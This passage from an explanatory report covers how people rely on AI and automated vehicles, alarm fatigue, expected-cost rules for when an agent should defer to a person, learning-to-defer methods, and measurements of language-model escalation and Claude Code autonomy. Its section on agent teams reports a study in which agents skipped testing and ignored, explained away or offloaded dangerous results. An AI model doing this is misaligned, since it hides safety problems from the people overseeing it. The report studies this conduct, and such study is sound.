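| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

People initially agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that people usually get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

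The researchers' method helps to explain why. They asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was, and it wrote a plausible case each time. Such an explanation supports an answer without indicating how likely it is to be right. Readers who don't know the subject, or don't want to make the effort, may judge the explanation by how fluent and expert it sounds. Some may trust a system more just because it explains its answers.

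Explanations did help when they contained visible mistakes. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it did not. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and a more capable model would probably do so less often.

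Sources let people check Theta's answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Overall, participants opened one in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for those who did not. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

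Other kinds of explanation have had different effects. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with a program's help, and for half of them highlighted the words that had most influenced the program. When people's first answer was wrong and the program's was right, they switched to the program's answer 39 per cent of the time with highlighting and 30 per cent without. When their first answer was right and the program's was wrong, they kept their own 69 per cent of the time with highlighting and 72 per cent without, a difference that could be chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong.

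Showing more of a system's workings can have the same drawback. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

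Agreement between the separate verdicts was no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80 per cent of the time, up from 71) but to override wrong advice less often (25 per cent, down from 37.5). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. The interface did not explain what a conflict implied about reliability, and each written explanation supported only its own verdict. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means, but they have not tested this.

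### Displays, sound and touch in cars

Drivers have no time to read an explanation, so car designers have tried displays that show the automation's uncertainty at a glance. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 people ride in a simulated self-driving car on a snowy road. Some of them had a display that continuously showed how well the car could drive itself. They took control faster when needed than those without the display, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also reported less trust in the car. The display had apparently helped them judge when they could relax and when they needed to pay attention.

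The same year, Johannes Beller and colleagues found that when the automation failed in a driving simulator, drivers had more time left before a collision if a symbol had shown them that the automation was uncertain. In 2019 Alexander Kunze and colleagues displayed the car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it. Drivers watched the road more when uncertainty rose and took over more safely, but the display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. Norman called for continual awareness, but a display that drivers have to keep checking uses up some of the attention that automation was supposed to free.

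Sound and touch can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. In a 2008 simulator experiment, J. J. Scott and Robert Gray warned 16 drivers by sight, sound or vibration when they were three or five seconds from hitting the vehicle in front. Drivers reacted fastest to vibration, and clearly faster than to the visual warning. The experiment tested collision warnings rather than alarms for handing control back to the driver. A vibration can also convey urgency much more easily than the reason for it. If a car can no longer detect the lane markings, a vibration could get the driver's attention while a display shows what is wrong.

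### Limits described before use

Designers can also tell people in advance what a machine cannot do. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends tutorials with examples of both correct and incorrect output, and describes the first period of use as especially important for setting expectations.

In a 2013 study, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested how describing a system's limits in advance affects trust and acceptance. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of an adaptive cruise control system. The first was correct, the second left out the system's problems, and the third included problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56-kilometre simulated motorway route three times in six weeks. Trust and acceptance grew among people who had read the correct description, even though they experienced the system's failures,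 but kept falling among people who had not been warned.

An honest description of a machine's limits therefore need not put people off. However, drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never experienced. A manual is poor preparation for roadworks that a driver meets once a year, though it may be enough for a cut-off they meet on every trip. The machine has to remind drivers of rare limits when they become relevant.

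### Why people ignore frequent warnings

A machine that warns people whenever it might be in trouble will produce mostly false alarms, even with an accurate detector, because real trouble is rare. Suppose a car cannot read the lane markings during one minute in every thousand. Its detector catches 99 per cent of those minutes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 minutes, it will produce about one real warning and ten false ones.

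People adjust to such odds. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten students responded to the alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A driver who did the same in the example above would ignore ten warnings out of eleven, probably including the real one. Ignoring most warnings is reasonable when a system is usually wrong, so telling people to be more vigilant is unlikely to change their behaviour. Developers face a similar problem with approval prompts in coding agents.

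Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more real problems, so it is better to make signals selective and match their strength to the consequences. If a line is faded on an empty, straight road, the car might change a colour on the dashboard. A faded line beside a barrier would justify a vibration and a spoken instruction.

Experiments with cars support this approach. In 2004 John Lee, Joshua Hoffman and Elizabeth Hayes tested collision warnings on drivers using an in-car email system. Warnings that grew stronger as the danger increased left a greater safety margin than a single alarm and led to fewer inappropriate responses to false warnings. Drivers also trusted the graded warnings more, and found a vibrating seat less annoying than a sound.

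In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared 71,350 warnings about drug interactions that doctors received at two medical centres using the same database of interactions. One centre ranked the warnings by severity and the other showed them all in the same way. Doctors heeded 29 per cent of the moderately severe warnings at the first centre and 10 per cent at the second. For the most severe warnings the figures were 100 and 34 per cent, but the first centre's software blocked those prescriptions, so doctors there could not override the warnings. The centres may also have differed in other ways.

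Stakes affect how carefully people check a machine's output, even without a warning. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to over-rely on a machine when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are rating the sentiment of a tweet. A warning that describes the consequences could encourage the same care in people who have not realised what is at stake.

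When a machine flags only some of its answers as uncertain, people may assume the rest are correct. This did not seem to happen in the medical experiment with hedges. People who saw first-person hedges still accepted most of the wrong answers that had no hedge, but they caught 44 per cent of them, compared with 33 per cent in the group that never saw hedges.

### What a good signal contains

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recommends alerting people at the right time "with guidance as to how to intervene". The experiments suggest that such an alert should identify what is uncertain, because people who saw impersonal hedges often blamed the question instead of the machine. It should also indicate how much the uncertainty matters, because the car buyers saw a conflict and had no reason to treat it as a warning. It should also tell people what they can do, because the participants who doubted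 a language model's answer had nothing better to replace it with.

On the Royal Majesty, such a signal might have read: "Satellite position lost. Estimated position may be miles off. Check by radar." The display would have removed the exact-looking coordinates or shown a widening margin of error, and an alarm would have sounded as the ship approached shallow water. An AI agent clearing out old files could report that it cannot tell what a folder is for and that the folder may hold the only copy of the accounts. It could then tell the user that they can keep the folder or look at its three newest files before deciding.

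## How a machine decides to pass a decision to a person

An AI agent that is unsure whether to delete a folder has to decide whether the question is worth interrupting someone. Asking takes up that person's time, but a wrong deletion may do the company far more harm. The simplest rule is to compare the two.

### The cost of asking and the cost of a mistake

Let p be the machine's chance of being right, c_w the cost of a wrong action, and c_l the cost of the labour when a person has to answer a question. Assume for now that a right action costs nothing and that the person always answers correctly. Then:

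expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_w

expected cost of asking = c_l

Asking is cheaper whenever c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which gives the rule:

ask when p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. If it is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98 per cent. If it is no worse than a question, the machine should never ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that no other threshold has a lower expected loss, as long as the machine's estimates of p are accurate. This is Chow's reject rule, with the demand on a person's attention as the penalty for rejecting a case.

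A poorly calibrated machine will sometimes act when it should ask, or ask when it should act. Suppose a mistake is four times as bad as asking, so the machine should act only when its chance of being right is above 75 per cent. If it overstates that chance by ten percentage points, it will also act when the true chance is between 65 and 75 per cent. At 66 per cent, the expected loss from acting is 0.34 × 4 = 1.36 times the loss from asking. An underconfident machine wastes people's time by asking about decisions it could have made itself.

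### When the person can be wrong too

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the rule for an AI model that can pass its task to a stronger model, which also makes mistakes. The algebra is the same when the helper is a person. If the person is right with probability q, asking costs the labour plus the risk of a human error:

expected cost of asking = c_l + (1 − q) × c_w

ask when p < q − c_l/c_w

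If the person is right 90 per cent of the time and a mistake is still four times as bad as a question, the threshold for acting alone falls from 75 to 65 per cent (0.9 − 0.25). A machine that is right 70 per cent of the time should then act alone, even though the person is more accurate. Asking would prevent an average of 0.2 mistakes per case, and 0.2 mistakes do only 0.8 times as much harm as one question.

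The person's accuracy also falls with little time to react, so a car should become less likely to pass a decision to its driver as time runs out. To apply the rule, the machine needs an estimate of the person's competence as well as its own, and how well people decide in these circumstances is a large question in itself.

An agent can sometimes gather more information before it decides. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that a folder is safe to delete. If the burden of one question counts as 1, the expected loss is 1.6 from deleting the folder and 1.4 from asking. Opening a few files is equally likely to raise the agent's confidence to 90 per cent or lower it to 30. Its confidence stays at 60 per cent on average, but it can now choose better. At 90 per cent it deletes the folder, with an expected loss of 0.4. At 30 per cent it asks, with an expected loss of 1.4. The average is 0.9, which is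 0.5 less than asking straight away, so opening the files is worthwhile if it is less than half as burdensome as a question. This works only if the extra step is harmless, which rules out deleting the folder to find out whether anyone needs it.

Shaikh's main result is that the avoidable cost depends on how well calibrated the confidence estimate is, so developers gain more from improving the estimate than from refining the rule. In a test with two small coding models, passing a problem to the larger model partway through the smaller one's attempt gave better results for the same cost than waiting until the attempt was finished to decide. But the test used a fixed threshold, so it did not check the calculation about waiting.

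The quality of the helper may matter more than when the machine asks for help. In simulated household tasks run by Piatrashyn and colleagues, a small model succeeded about 68 per cent of the time alone. It succeeded 77 per cent of the time when it passed random steps to GPT-5.2, and 81 per cent when it passed on the steps with the highest uncertainty. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from access to a better model. An agent that relies on people has more reason to choose carefully when to ask, because people, unlike a large model, get tired of answering questions.

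### Interrupting someone who is busy

How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when it arrives. Horvitz accounted for this in LookOut, a program that offered to arrange meetings mentioned in emails. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and used it to compare the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing.

Suppose LookOut scores 1 when it does what the user wants, whether that means making an appointment or leaving the user alone, and 0 when it does the opposite. Asking scores 0.8 either way, because the user gets the right result but has to answer a question. LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 20 per cent, ask if it is between 20 and 80 per cent, and make the appointment if it is higher. If the user is concentrating on something else and the score for asking drops to 0.6, LookOut should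 ask only between 40 and 60 per cent. If that score falls below 0.5, LookOut should never ask.

Horvitz pointed out that attention affects the other values too. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in another task, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so it should act even when it is less certain. Users could set these values or choose the two thresholds directly.

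LookOut also timed its offers of help. Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before they opened their calendars, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz et al., 1999) applied similar reasoning to notifications about new email, weighing the disruption from an interruption against the harm from a delay. An agent clearing out files could similarly save its questions about folders until the user takes a break, provided that nothing else depends on the answers.

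If the user ignored its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This was safe because it added no appointment and left the calendar unchanged. An agent that asks whether to delete a folder needs an equally safe default, such as keeping the folder, so that it doesn't treat silence as permission.

### Learning where the person is stronger

People are better at some cases than others, which the single number used so far for the person's accuracy doesn't capture. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed a method called learning to defer. Developers train a machine on past cases that include both the person's decisions and the right answers, and the machine learns to hand over the cases where the person is likely to do better.

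They give the example of a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. It is often wrong about melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment. A program that abstains on low confidence will pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its doubts. Suppose the two have the following accuracy on 100 images of each kind:

| Type of case | Program right | Doctor right |
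|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 90 | 98 |
| Unpigmented | 70 | 60 |

The program alone gets 160 of the 200 cases right, and the doctor alone gets 158. If the program passes on every case where its confidence is below 80 per cent, it keeps only the pigmented cases, and the pair gets 90 + 60 = 150 right, fewer than either gets alone. If the program instead passes on the pigmented cases, where the doctor is stronger, the pair gets 98 + 70 = 168 right.

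Learning to defer and learning to abstain differ only slightly in their mathematics. During training, a program that learns to defer is penalized for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. A program that learns to abstain receives a fixed penalty for every case it passes on. Abstention is therefore the special case of deferral in which the person is equally good on every case.

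Madras and colleagues also wanted to make decisions fairer. If a judge is biased against a group of defendants, a less biased program should pass the judge fewer of that group's cases. They tested the idea with simulated decision-makers, some highly accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. They found that learning to defer could make the whole system more accurate and fairer, though real people's faults may be less regular than those in the simulations.

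The obvious way to build such a system is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the expert will be right, then follow whichever is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the first model then wastes part of its limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate the answers with a straight line. A line fitted to everyone suits neither group, but a model that ignores the expert's group can fit the other one well.

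Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass to the expert" as one more possible answer and train all the answers together. Training rewards the model for giving the right answer and, on examples the expert got right, for passing as well. They prove that the ideal result of this training is a model that passes whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This comparison leaves out the expert's time, which a developer can account for by adding a penalty for passing.

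The method needs a record of how people decided similar cases, and it assumes they will keep deciding the same way. If the doctor leaves, the program may send the successor the cases that he or she is bad at. Madras and colleagues suggested collecting decisions from many people, since their errors often follow common patterns. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have since extended the method from one expert to several, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the case where the available experts change.

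### A test on medical images

The best-known medical application of the idea is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. CoDoC learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic AI and when to defer to clinicians, but does not read scans itself. It works with diagnostic models from several manufacturers.

The researchers tested CoDoC on breast-cancer and tuberculosis screening. In British breast screening, two specialists read each mammogram and an arbitration step settles disagreements. Compared with that system, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms while missing no more cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. Improving both accuracy and workload was impressive, because a program that abstains more often usually becomes more accurate only by giving people more work.

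The results came from existing records, and Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical. The clinicians had read the images during ordinary screening. In real use they would see fewer cases, in a different mix, and they might know that a machine had passed those cases to them. The study could not measure how these differences would affect their judgment.

### Whether language models follow the rule

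CoDoC had records of how often clinicians and the diagnostic AI were right. A language model usually has to judge how likely it is to be right, and weigh the consequences, without such records. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions. In the main tests, the models predicted whether guests would keep their hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A side test used moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

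Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. To separate a model's willingness to act from its estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers told it how likely a prediction was to be correct. For example, they might tell it that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half its cases to a person, which they called its implicit threshold.

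| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A model with a low threshold acts readily, although the paper's introduction mistakenly states the opposite. GPT-5-mini would usually act on a prediction with a 60 per cent chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, would usually pass the decision to a person even at 85 per cent. If a model's threshold is over 100 per cent, the fitted line implies that it would pass most decisions to a person even if its predictions were certain to be right. The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could get far more questions, or far more unapproved actions,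 without changing its instructions.

The researchers then removed the note about accuracy and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases on. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 per cent. On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80 per cent of the time, close to its actual 78 per cent, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. The inference assumes that models use their own estimates the same way they use a figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

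Stating the costs helped, especially when the model also reasoned before deciding. The researchers told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, which makes 75 per cent the right threshold, and counted how often each made the cheaper choice:

| Conditions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
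| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen because it made the model's predictions more accurate but also made it pass fewer cases to a person. Moon likewise found that small models largely ignored a stated confidence threshold. These results suggest that a model has to work through the cost comparison before the figures affect its decisions.

Training produced the largest gain. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B further on worked examples, which showed how to get the error rate from the accuracy in the note, multiply it by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose the option with the lower expected cost in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, including those about films, which were not in its training examples.

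Without the note, the model's score fell to about 84 per cent. Fine-tuning had taught it to use an estimate of its accuracy but not to make one, so it did the arithmetic correctly with an invented figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. When the penalty for a mistake was 50 times the penalty for a question, the threshold was 98 per cent, and an invented accuracy of 80 per cent usually still led to the right choice. When the penalty for a mistake was four times as large, the threshold was 75 per cent and the score fell to between 48 and 68 per cent, little better than chance.

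All eight models are older than today's leading ones, and every task had only two possible answers. The study also treated the recorded human decision as always correct. Real agents have to deal with people who make mistakes and with downsides that nobody has stated.

### Asking when help would make a difference

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that an agent should estimate how likely help is to improve its result, not just how likely it is to fail alone. They describe an agent that confidently declares a patient healthy when further tests by a clinician would reveal Alzheimer's disease. If the agent asked for help only when its confidence was low, it would not consult the clinician.

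One system runs alongside an agent and decides when to ask for help. It scores each case by how useful help is likely to be, asks for help if the score is above a threshold, and adjusts the threshold as results come in. It is designed to ask as seldom as possible while keeping missed support below a chosen limit. Missed support is the share of cases in which the agent acted alone, out of all the cases in which help would have clearly improved the result.

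Nobody finds out whether help would have been useful unless the agent asks. An agent that never asks about spreadsheets will never learn that it misreads them. The system therefore also asks about a small, random share of the cases it would otherwise handle without asking. These questions may look pointless to the person who receives them, but they make it possible to measure the error rate.

The researchers tested the system on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. It asked far less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when that model decided for itself, and it missed a similar or smaller number of useful opportunities to ask. Its weakness is that it counts every missed opportunity equally, so failing to ask before deleting the only copy of the accounts counts the same as failing to ask before misfiling a memo. A company would have to put the severity of mistakes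 back into the calculation.

### When a coding agent stops to ask

Experiments like these fix the costs and the right answers in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead describes ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, up to early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

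Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to get diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent), ask for missing passwords or other access (12 per cent), and get approval before acting (11 per cent).

At least 59 per cent of the stops therefore concerned what the user wanted or would permit, rather than whether Claude could do the work. Weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking supports many such questions. If two designs are equally good and only the user knows which one they want, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly, while the user can almost always give the right answer. Asking is then worthwhile if the harm is more than twice the burden.

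Claude asked questions more often as tasks became harder, but Anthropic warns against reading too much into this pattern. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features may affect how often it stops. The figures don't measure whether each question prevented a mistake, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.)

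Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate counts only the problems that users noticed. The same habits may be less safe in other fields, because programmers can test an agent's work by running it, while a lawyer might have to repeat much of the research to check a legal argument.

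### Approving a plan instead of every step

An agent that asks before every action follows a fixed rule rather than judging for itself when to ask. Anthropic lets users set such rules for each kind of action, so Claude may always read a calendar, for example, but need approval to send an invitation. When a task takes dozens of actions, however, users sometimes stop paying attention to the approval prompts, as people do with frequent alarms.

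In Anthropic's Claude Code, Plan Mode has Claude set out everything it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before approving it as a whole. The user can still step in while Claude carries out the plan. This replaces dozens of hurried decisions with one careful decision about the overall strategy, which is where Anthropic finds that users most want a say.

A plan can't cover what the agent hasn't discovered yet. Someone might approve "delete files older than ten years" before either party knows that those files include the accounts. Plan Mode therefore reduces routine questions, but the agent must still recognise when circumstances no longer match the plan. Anthropic tries to train Claude to do this by placing it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of making assumptions. In one of Anthropic's examples, an expense claim fails because a hotel charge is over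 the nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit or the other rules, so it asks whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

How much an agent consults its user is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for the user, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It argues that developers can choose the role independently of the agent's capability. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work but asks for preferences and expert knowledge, so it needs some idea of what that user knows. The framework does not specify when the agent should ask.

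### Teams of agents

Many agents now work in teams, where a question may also go unasked because each agent leaves the problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. A person should decide which goal to relax, but the agents worked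 without human input, and the experiment measured which goal they favoured.

Teams gave much more weight to cost than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis patients caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models. However, more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

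The researchers found that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer dangerous results. When they came across one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility in people. In agents, it can be a side effect of following instructions well, because developers train them to stay within their assigned tasks.

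One remedy required coders to escalate any safety problem they came across to the manager, who then decided what to do. This did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did having agents review one another's work. A likely reason is that a reporting rule doesn't help if an agent never looks for problems.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to roughly the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and close to it on the news task for every model but one. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

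The safety lead was another agent, which could repair the program but could not decide whether the hospital should spend more money. A person who supervises such a team through its manager hears about that conflict only if a coder notices it, the coder reports it, and the manager passes the report on. If each step happens 80 per cent of the time, the person hears about the conflict about half the time.

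## How control is handed back in cars and aircraft

A driver or pilot has to take over a vehicle that is already moving, whereas an office worker can usually read an agent's question before anything else happens. The handover in a car or aircraft can therefore fail even when the machine has detected its limit and signalled in time.

Carmakers classify their systems by the levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may look away while the system is on but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car does not need a driver as long as it stays within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the distinction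 between Levels 2 and 3 "both highly technical and highly tenuous". They ask how a Level 3 driver who has stopped watching the road could know what action to take.

### From the warning to steady driving

Suppose the car at the roadworks has a Level 3 system and its driver is reading messages on a phone. The car detects that the lane markings are disappearing and sounds an alarm. The driver looks up, puts down the phone and sees cones, fresh tarmac and a lorry in the next lane. The driver has to work out what the car could not handle, choose between braking and steering, move hands and feet to the controls, and act. The driver then has to hold a steady course between the cones.

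The steps do not always come in this order. A startled driver can grab the wheel before understanding anything about the road ahead.

A handover can also fail because the driver doesn't notice the alert. Carsten and Martens reviewed the dashboards of Level 2 cars and found that the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class turned a steering-wheel symbol from green to grey when the steering system was on but not working properly. Without a sound to accompany the change, drivers who were watching the road, as they were supposed to, would probably miss it until the car began to drift.

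### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) assembled the largest collection of measurements in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the car's request, or the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers about 98 metres.

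Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which shows more clearly what speeds drivers up or slows them down:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone, against not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| More time available, against less | +1.35 seconds |
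| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 second |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| Request by sound or vibration, against a visual signal only | −1.41 seconds |

The last two rows are each based on five or fewer studies. The second row shows that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so takeover time does not simply measure how fast people can react. A short takeover time may mean only that the driver had to hurry. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds.

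Engineers also have to allow for the slowest drivers, whose times are hidden in an average. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied much more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in situations that were not urgent.

Ordinary drivers probably take over more slowly than the participants in the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and people in a simulator generally expect something to happen. If people respond one second faster to their second takeover request than to their first, drivers who get one request a year will be slower than participants who get several in an afternoon. Zhang and colleagues also could not test the effect of how long the car had been driving itself, because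 many of the original papers did not report it.

A driver's first intervention is also a poor measure of control. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the meta-analysis examined takeover time, not takeover quality. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning decided faster but generally drove worse. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

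Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews of how much warning drivers need before taking over. According to one, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds is adequate, though this depends on the driver and the situation. Both figures concern taking over successfully, which may happen long before the driver's steering has settled.

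### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why the person is so often unready. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. The operator has to watch a machine that supposedly does the job better, and take over when it fails. Those failures tend to be the hardest cases, so the operator needs more skill than before while getting less practice. (The long-term loss of skill is a separate problem.)

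Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of how it was behaving. The driver at the roadworks has only seconds to reach a similar understanding of the situation.

She also observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. This happened in 1985 on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, in an accident that Communications of the ACM cites as a failed takeover. An engine lost power, and the autopilot was correcting to keep the wings level, but the crew did not realise how much correction the aircraft needed. After the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

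Telling operators to pay closer attention does not solve the problem. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this sustained watching vigilance, and Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep it up for much longer than half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm wasn't working.

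Research on cars shows the same tendency. Studies that Carsten and Martens cite found that drivers of highly automated cars spent 30 to 70 per cent less time looking at the road. Some people fell asleep on test tracks even though the researchers had warned them the system might fail. In another experiment, participants could not keep the car on the road when the automation failed just before a bend.

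More reliable automation makes each handover more dangerous, because the person has had longer to stop paying attention. But handovers also become rarer, so driving does not necessarily become more dangerous overall. Suppose a car hands control back 100 times a year and its driver mishandles 1 per cent of the handovers, which gives one failure a year. If an improved version hands control back ten times a year and the driver, now less attentive, mishandles 5 per cent, there is one failure every two years. If the driver mishandles 20 per cent, there are two failures a year, and the improvement has made things worse. Better automation reduces failures only if the share of handovers mishandled grows by a smaller factor than the number of handovers shrinks.

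### Air France 447

Airline pilots have more time to recover than drivers do and, as Norman notes in *The Human Side of Automation*, train regularly in simulators. The crew of Air France flight 447 had several minutes and still lost control, according to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigators.

Early on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, because it could not fly safely on false speeds. An alarm sounded, and one of the co-pilots announced almost at once that he had the controls, a response fast enough to count as an excellent takeover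 by the measure used in most car studies.

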